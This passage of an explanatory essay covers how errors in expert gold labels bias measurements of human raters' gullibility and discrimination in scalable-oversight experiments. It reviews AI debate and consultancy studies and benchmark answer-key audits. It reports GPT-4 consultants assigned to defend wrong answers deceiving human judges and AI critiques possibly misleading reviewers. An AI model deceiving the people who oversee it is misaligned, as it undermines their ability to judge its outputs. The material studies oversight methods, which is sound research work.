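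When both groups accept sound critiques equally often, the last term is zero and wrong labels only shrink the difference. But when one group accepts more of the sound critiques, the order can reverse. Clara, the careful rater from the ferry quiz, accepted 90% of sound critiques and 20% of unsound ones. Suppose another rater, Diego, accepts 50% and 30%. With the labels from the set of 1,000:

| Rater | True *g* | Measured *g*′ | True *s* − *g* | Measured *s*′ − *g*′ |
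|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 20% | 42.5% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Diego | 30% | 36.4% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Clara is the better rater on both counts but appears more gullible, because she accepts most of the sound critiques that the experts mislabelled. For these two raters, the order on measured gullibility reverses once more than 20% of the "unsound" labels are wrong. Measured discrimination still ranks them correctly, because the wrong labels shrink both raters' scores by the same factor. Errors that raters share with the experts could upset this ranking too, for example if one group of raters had the same training as the experts.

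Comparisons between kinds of critique are riskier, because each kind can have its own rate of label errors. Suppose raters accept 25% of unsound AI-written critiques, 15% of unsound human-written ones, and 80% of sound critiques of either kind. If 10% of the "unsound" labels on the AI critiques are wrong, measured gullibility is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 80% = 30.5%. If half of the "unsound" labels on the human critiques are wrong, measured gullibility is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 80% = 47.5%. The experimenter would conclude that raters are more gullible about human critiques, when they are actually more gullible about AI ones. The ranking by discrimination (the acceptance rate for sound critiques minus the rate for unsound ones) also reverses. Even if every "sound" label is right, measured discrimination falls from 0.55 to 0.50 for the AI critiques and from 0.65 to 0.33 for the human ones.

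This pattern also occurs in medical studies that compare patients with healthy people. According to Walter and Irwig, errors that are equally common in both groups weaken the measured association, while unequal errors can bias it in either direction.

Using the same correction for both kinds of critique may make the comparison less accurate. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges mark two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. On biology questions, one judge's discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.38 for one model's answers but 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, using the same correction for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The resulting bias is inversely proportional to discrimination, so it is largest for poor judges. In Fiedler's simulations, a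 large enough difference in discrimination made the corrected comparison less accurate than the raw one. An experimenter comparing two kinds of critique should therefore estimate the label errors for each kind separately.

### Four ways to handle contested critiques

The formulas treat every critique as truly sound or truly unsound. When a label is contested, the experimenter doesn't know which the critique is and has to choose how to count the rater's answer. Suppose experts labelled 100 critiques unsound, but 20 of those labels are contested, with 70% of experts calling each critique unsound and 30% calling it sound. Raters accepted 35 of the 100 critiques, made up of 15 of the contested ones and 20 of the other 80.

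| Method | Calculation | Gullibility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority's label | 35 ÷ 100 | 35% |
| Exclude contested critiques | 20 ÷ 80 | 25% |
| Count each contested critique as 0.7 of an unsound one | (20 + 0.7 × 15) ÷ (80 + 0.7 × 20) | 32.4% |
| Bounds | 20 ÷ 85 to 35 ÷ 95 | 23.5% to 36.8% |

The raters' answers are the same in every row. The experimenter should choose the main method before seeing those answers, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever figure suits the hypothesis.

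**Majority vote** works well if experts err independently. If three experts each mislabel 5% of critiques, the majority label will be wrong for only 0.7%. In the set of 1,000 critiques, that would lower measured gullibility from 39% to about 24%. But a majority vote does not correct a mistake that most experts share. Walter and Irwig also warn that observers who often disagree with the majority are not necessarily less accurate, since they may be using different criteria.

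Excluding contested critiques removes doubtful labels but also makes the set easier. Among critiques labelled unsound, raters accepted 75% of the 20 contested ones and 25% of the others. Mislabelling alone can't explain this gap. If 30% of the contested critiques are actually sound and raters accept all six, they would accept only three or four of the other 14 at the usual rate, for a total of nine or ten instead of 15. The contested group therefore probably includes unusually persuasive unsound critiques, which a study of gullibility most needs. The 25% is a fair result for clear-cut critiques but probably an underestimate for unsound critiques in general. Excluding contested critiques from the group labelled sound may similarly remove the ones that raters find hard to accept, which would make discrimination look better than it is. Walter and Irwig describe a similar problem in medicine,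 where a proposal to analyse only people whose two assessments agreed gives biased results.

**Probabilistic labels** keep every critique and give each one a probability of being sound. The 32.4% in the table uses the experts' votes as probabilities. This is correct if raters accept the sound and unsound critiques within the contested group equally often. If raters can tell the two apart, some acceptances counted as gullible reflect good judgement, and the estimate is too high. If acceptance instead depends only on true soundness, the experimenter should plot acceptance against the probability of soundness and extend the line to a probability of zero, as in the correction formula. In this example the line would put *s* at 192%, so acceptance can't depend only on true soundness.

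The share of experts who vote for a label may be a poor estimate of the probability that it is correct, because experts differ in accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the true answers. The method can start by treating the majority's answers as true and estimating how often each observer errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

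Walter and Irwig fitted this kind of model to chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers, in which three readers looked for thickening of the lining around the lungs. They estimated that one reader wrongly saw thickening in 1.1% of healthy men and another in 3.5%. Their figures imply that a man had a 27% chance of having thickening if only the first reader saw it, and a 6% chance if only the second did. A majority vote would label both men healthy. The model's estimates of the share of cases each reader missed were also higher than those based on the majority vote, for instance 24% instead of 15% for one reader.

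This method assumes that observers' errors are independent, so it has the same weakness as the earlier corrections. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that the reader who seemed least accurate may only have looked that way because the other two made the same mistakes. An experimenter who uses the method on critiques would be wise to include some with planted flaws and check that the model classifies them correctly.

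An experimenter can put bounds on gullibility without assuming who is right about the contested labels or whether the errors are independent. In the example, the experimenter assumes only that the 80 uncontested labels are correct, and allows that any of the 20 contested critiques might be sound. Gullibility is lowest if the 15 contested critiques that raters accepted are all sound and the five they rejected are all unsound. Raters then accepted 20 of the 85 unsound critiques, or 23.5%. Gullibility is highest if only the five rejected critiques are sound, in which case raters accepted 35 of 95, or 36.8%.

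The range widens if the labels of some "sound" critiques are contested too. With ten such critiques, nine of which raters accepted, gullibility could be anywhere from 20/86 (23.3%) to 44/104 (42.3%). Neither range includes sampling error, which for 35 acceptances out of 100 would be about 9 percentage points either way.

To compare two groups of raters who read the same critiques, the experimenter should apply each possible relabelling to both groups. Suppose 100 critiques are labelled unsound, and 20 of those labels are contested. The first group accepts 35 of the critiques, including 15 contested ones, and the second accepts 28, including four contested ones. With the original labels, the first group looks more gullible, at 35% against 28%. If all 20 contested critiques are in fact sound, they no longer count towards gullibility, and the rates become 20/80 (25%) for the first group and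 24/80 (30%) for the second. Because the ranking depends on the contested labels, the experimenter shouldn't claim that either group is more gullible.

### Raters who are rightly unsure

Some experiments ask raters for the probability that a critique is sound. Suppose a rater says 70% about a critique that 70% of experts call sound and 30% call unsound. One common scoring rule penalises the squared distance between the rater's answer and the label, which is 1 for sound and 0 for unsound. If the experimenter labels the critique "sound" because most experts did, the rater gets a penalty of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, while a rater who says 100% gets none. If another expert later persuades the experimenter to change the label to "unsound", the 70% answer gets a penalty of 0.49.

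If the critique has a 70% chance of being sound, the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%. Saying 70% gives the lowest expected penalty of any answer. Marking a rater wrong for saying 70% would penalise a good estimate and reward overconfidence. The experimenter should either calculate the expected penalty, as here, or leave the critique out of the score and report the answers to it separately.

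This doesn't apply to disputes caused by misreading, because the experimenter can resolve those first and score raters against the settled label. If the experts differ only over standards, 70% is the share of them who hold one standard, and it may not be the probability of anything the rater was asked about. The experimenter could then ask raters to estimate what share of experts would accept the critique.

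A small panel also gives only a rough estimate of the share of experts who would accept a critique. If seven out of ten accept it, the share among all similar experts could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, so a rater who says 50% may be just as reasonable as one who says 70%.

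## What happened when gold labels were checked again

Some researchers have rechecked their gold labels after scoring people or AI models against them, so we don't have to rely only on assumed error rates. The most useful case is a debate experiment at New York University, because people who had read the source texts also rated whether the official answers were right.

### One expert or two

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested whether people find the truth more often after hearing two opposing experts than after hearing one. They took hard questions from QuALITY, the quiz about long stories, and kept the official answer and the best distractor. Nineteen people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as judges and debaters.

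The debaters read the story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, up to 250 of them quotations, and software marked the genuine quotations. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was:

*score* = log<sub>2</sub>(*p*) − 0.05*t*

Here *p* is the judge's final probability for the official answer, and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Judges do best under this rule by reporting what they believe and stopping when they would learn little from another round.

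In the consultancies, the single expert had a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues ran both formats with human experts and with GPT-4, for a total of 413 sessions, all with human judges.

| Format | Sessions | Judge chose the official answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
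| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

The gap between the two human formats is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The consultancies also began about four months after the debates, with a somewhat different mix of participants.

Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were right more often when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could work out the right answer by catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie. A gullibility rate measured with one set of arguments may therefore be a poor guide to how people would respond to better ones.

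Some judges were deceived despite being skeptical. One question asks why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sold small arms to some Cubans. The official answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his plans, and the distractor is that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. A consultant defending the distractor quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." When the judge asked what evidence there was for the other answer, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest, but not that Pashkov had planted their invoice in a stolen car. The judge chose the distractor with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

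That counts as a deception, just as it would have if the judge had been 99% sure. In a debate on the same question, the opponent quoted the passage about the invoice, and the judge ended up 99% sure of the official answer. Judges also failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant in 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistaken judgment.

### How many official answers were wrong

After each session, the debaters rated the official answer from 1 (wrong) to 5 (right), knowing the full story. They gave it a 3, meaning that both answers were equally defensible, 10% of the time. They gave it a 2 in 1% of cases and a 1 in another 2%. Michael and colleagues treated each 3 as a coin toss and estimated that a judge who always knew the truth would match the official answers about 92.5% of the time. (The rounded percentages give 92%.)

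The debaters were not ideal auditors, because each had just spent several rounds defending one of the answers, and one who had lost might prefer to blame the question. But they had read the story and searched it for evidence on both sides, which is more than most people who check answer keys do.

The researchers also looked for causes of each mistaken judgement in the human sessions. They tagged a "bad question", meaning one with a false presupposition or a plainly wrong answer, in 13% of the misjudged debates and 4% of the misjudged consultancies, which implies 3 of 24 and 1 of 25. The table shows two ways of allowing for bad labels.

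| | Human debates | Human consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the official answers | 84% | 74% |
| Accuracy without the mistakes tagged "bad question" | 86% | 75% |
| Accuracy if 7.5% of official answers are wrong | 90% | 78% |

The last row assumes that judges' mistakes are independent of mistakes in the key. If *a* is the judge's true accuracy, the measured accuracy is 0.925*a* + 0.075(1 − *a*), because a judge who picks the wrong answer scores a point when the key is wrong too. Solving for *a* gives:

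*a* = (measured accuracy − 0.075) ÷ 0.85

By this calculation, wrong labels explain about two-fifths of the apparent error in debates and a sixth in consultancies. Estimates based on the tags are lower, at an eighth and a twenty-fifth, partly because the tag covers only plainly bad questions, while the 7.5% also includes arguable ones. Even if judges had failed on every mislabelled question, wrong labels would explain only about half of the apparent error in debates and less than a third in consultancies.

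Correcting for random label errors increases debate's advantage from about 10 points to 12, because these errors move both scores towards 50%. The correction also increases the uncertainty by the same factor, so the evidence that debate is better gets no stronger.

Label errors would also change the 40% deception rate only modestly. At worst, 7.5% of the answers that dishonest consultants defended were actually right, and judges accepted all of them. The true rate would then be (0.40 − 0.075) ÷ 0.925, or 35%. Sampling error is larger, at roughly 14 percentage points either way, because there were only about 48 dishonest consultancies.

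### Guessing what the question writer meant

Michael and colleagues told judges to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, rather than choose the answer best supported by the story, and explained how the questions had been written. They acknowledge that when a question is ambiguous or faulty, a debate becomes an argument about what the writer intended and what mistakes they might have made.

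One question is about the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors in the story "Rx", with the options "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown". The first debater said that neither was right and quoted a passage showing that the doctors practised medicine and surgery, but then argued that the writer must have been thinking of blood and brain, since the Red Doctor runs blood tests. The judge was confused and chose "Unknown" with 60% confidence. This matched the key, so the session counts as a correct judgement.

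Judges sometimes reasoned about the question writer before hearing any evidence. One question asked for the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a person with a modified body. The judge leaned slightly towards reduced prison sentences, partly because that answer seemed too clever for someone to have invented as a distractor. Such reasoning is sensible if the aim is to match the answer key, but it has nothing to do with recognising a good argument.

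The two best judges may have learned to predict the answer key, including its mistakes. Between them they judged 36 human debates and matched the key every time. If the key was 92.5% accurate, someone who always knew the truth but couldn't predict the writers' mistakes would have only about a 6% chance of doing that. Luck could also explain the result, since these two were singled out for having the best records. But participants learned the official answer after every session, so they had many chances to learn how the question writers thought.

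Mistakes in the answer key also complicate the finding that judges were overconfident. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they matched the key 88% of the time. A judge who understood every story perfectly and always said 99% would match the key only about 92.5% of the time, and so would also look overconfident. Since the task was to predict the key, that judge should have allowed for mistakes in it. But in an experiment on whether raters can recognise sound critiques, the same excess confidence would not be a fault.

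### Downgrading "flawless" answers

The debaters could check the official answers against the story. When McAleese and colleagues had "flawless" ChatGPT answers rechecked, reviewers substantially downgraded 24% of them with an AI critique, compared with 6% without one.

McAleese and colleagues take the result as evidence that the critic found hundreds of real errors in ChatGPT's training data. This is plausible. Even without a critique, second raters thought some "flawless" answers were poor, so the first ratings were not fully reliable. In another part of the study, contractors who received the critic's comments often deleted some of them, so they did not accept everything they read.

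Alternatively, the critiques may have persuaded reviewers to mark down good answers. Most of the "flawless" tasks did not involve code, although the researchers had trained the critic on code. A reviewer who could not easily check an obscure complaint might have accepted it anyway.

Selection could even explain the whole gap, since the reviewers with critiques saw only answers that the critic had flagged. Suppose the critic had flagged a quarter of the "flawless" answers, including every one that an unaided second rater would have downgraded. The 6% of answers that such a rater would have downgraded would then make up 24% of the flagged ones, even if the critiques influenced no one.

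A better experiment would take only flagged answers and randomly decide whether each reviewer sees the critique. The difference between the two groups would be the critique's effect. Experts would then have to check every reported fault, including the ones that reviewers ignored, because the same effect can come from good judgement or from gullibility. Here are two invented outcomes for 500 answers shown with critiques:

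| | Critic is often right | Critic is seldom right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a real fault reported | 150 | 25 |
| Reviewers downgraded | 110 | 20 |
| Answers with a false fault reported | 350 | 475 |
| Reviewers downgraded | 10 | 100 |
| All downgraded answers | 120 (24%) | 120 (24%) |
| Gullibility rate | 3% | 21% |

Nearly all the downgrades were justified in the first outcome, but five out of six were unjustified in the second. The experts would need to run the code or look up the facts as well as read the critiques. A few critiques of planted flaws would help check the experts' labels.

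### Ambiguous questions in lost debates

The share of wrong judgements that come from bad questions depends heavily on the source of the questions. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI models as debaters and judges, and read 24 debates in which their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Half the debates used questions from TruthfulQA, which are designed to tempt models into repeating common falsehoods, and half used artificial logic problems from ProntoQA.

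| Main cause of the mistake | TruthfulQA | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Question was ambiguous | 6 | 0 |
| Judge made a logical error | 1 | 11 |
| Honest debater argued poorly | 2 | 1 |
| Judge overlooked part of the question | 2 | 0 |
| Judge needed outside information | 1 | 0 |

In the six ambiguous cases, the debater defending the answer labelled wrong won by interpreting the question in a way that supported that answer. If the interpretation was reasonable, the judge may have accepted a fair argument.

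This is unlikely with the logic problems, because their rules are explicit and Kenton and colleagues made each wrong answer by reversing statements in a correct chain of reasoning. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use that criticism. These are much better examples of a judge being persuaded by bad reasoning, although an AI judge's mistakes may not resemble a person's.

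Twelve debates per set are too few for a precise estimate. If six of 12 mistakes involve an ambiguous TruthfulQA question, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Kenton and colleagues also read only debates that the judge got wrong. Some of the debates it got right may have involved equally ambiguous questions for which it happened to choose the official interpretation.

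### Checking only the disagreements

People naturally recheck a label when a capable person or model disagrees with it. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, Pietroń, Gampel and colleagues (2025) scored models on two collections whose labels are open to such doubt. In one, seven crowd workers had marked each sentence as an argument for a position, an argument against it, or no argument (kappa = 0.723). In the other, the labels came from the "pro" and "con" lists on debating websites. Pietroń and colleagues found that some entries were off topic, were not arguments, or merely rephrased the conclusion.

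The samples had 200 entries each, and GPT-4o agreed with the crowd workers' labels on about 82%, or 164 of the 200. Suppose a researcher rereads the other 36 and decides that in ten of them the label was wrong and the model was right. Correcting those labels raises the model's score to 174, or 87%. But the researcher hasn't checked the 164 agreements, where correcting a wrong label would lower the score. If ten of those labels are also wrong, the model's true score is still 164.

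This kind of checking can also make one of two equally good models look much better. Suppose a second model also scores 164. It gives the wrong answer on the ten corrected entries and the right answer on the ten mislabelled entries that nobody has checked. The corrections lower its score to 154, so the first model now leads 87% to 77%. If the researcher had checked the second model's disagreements instead, the second model would have led by the same margin.

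Human raters benefit in the same way. In a hypothetical experiment, raters accepted 35 of 100 critiques labelled unsound and 80 of 100 labelled sound. Experts had mislabelled 15 critiques in each group.

| Critique's label | Raters' response | Critiques | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | Accepted | 35 | 10 |
| Unsound | Rejected | 65 | 5 |
| Sound | Accepted | 80 | 12 |
| Sound | Rejected | 20 | 3 |

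Measured gullibility is 35%. If the experimenter rechecks only the 35 critiques labelled unsound that raters accepted, ten turn out to be sound, and gullibility falls to 25/90, or 28%. Checking all 200 critiques adds 12 unsound ones that both the experts and the raters had judged to be sound. There are now 100 unsound critiques, of which raters accepted 37. Gullibility is therefore 37%, slightly above the original estimate, whereas the partial check had lowered it.

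Michael and colleagues' "bad question" tags have this limitation because the researchers applied them only to mistaken judgements. They would never have tagged the question about the two doctors, because the judge got it "right". The debaters' ratings covered correct judgements as well, so they don't have this limitation.

Partial checks are common when building tests for AI models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, compared the answer keys of several exams with the models' answers and reviewed a question only if no more than one model matched the key. This review found two mistakes in a high-school exam, but it would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave.

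*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) describes a fuller check of mathematics questions written at a workshop. All the contributors could see every question with its solution and the models' answers, and an AI model then reviewed every question for errors. In the last stage, the question writers concentrated on problems that no model had solved. That stage could remove unfairly hard questions, but not questions where the answer key was wrong and the models had given the same wrong answer. The earlier stages gave people and a model a chance to notice those.

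### Audits of whole question sets

The largest of these audits covered all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test that specialists wrote for AI models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts judge each question, its official answer and its written solution. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times. Internal experts then reviewed this evidence and passed a question unchanged only if they saw no problem with its wording or answer.

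| Result | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Passed after repairs | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Two expert teams repaired the questions independently, and internal experts chose or combined their versions. The 46% includes repairs to the wording or the written solution, not only to wrong answers. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or official answer had been wrong. If the whole gain came from those questions, roughly a quarter of the test had serious faults.

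An error rate anywhere near that would be a serious problem for an experimenter who used the original key to label critiques. The questions were written by specialists, who still made mistakes, and because the questions were difficult, those mistakes would have been harder for anyone else to catch.

Some of the models' gain may come from how the audit worked. Zhai and colleagues flagged questions where the models' attempts strongly disagreed with the official answer. Checkers were therefore more likely to notice a wrong official answer that the models rejected than one they repeated. Experts examined every question and made the final decisions, so the problem is milder than if they had checked only the disagreements.

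Zhai and colleagues classed 689 questions as uncertain, for example because experts could not settle a disagreement or the question needed knowledge that the team lacked. They published these questions separately, with the reason for each doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it. Experimenters could publish their contested critiques in the same way.

Choosing the questions to check without looking at anyone's answers prevents models from influencing which ones are checked. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how models handle misleading context, did this with a sample of 150 of its 959 main questions. Two annotators checked each question against three criteria. Both approved 149, and the remaining question had a confirmed fault. One fault in 150 is consistent with a true fault rate of up to about 4%. This low rate is weak evidence about the fault rate in harder material.

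A random sample of critiques might include very few of the unsound ones that raters accepted. The experimenter can instead sample from each of the four combinations of label and response, and have experts check the critiques without seeing the label or the response. If 5 of 20 checked critiques in a group of 80 have the wrong label, an estimated 20 in the whole group do. Adding up the estimates for all four groups gives corrected values of *s* and *g* that account for mistakes that raters and experts both made.
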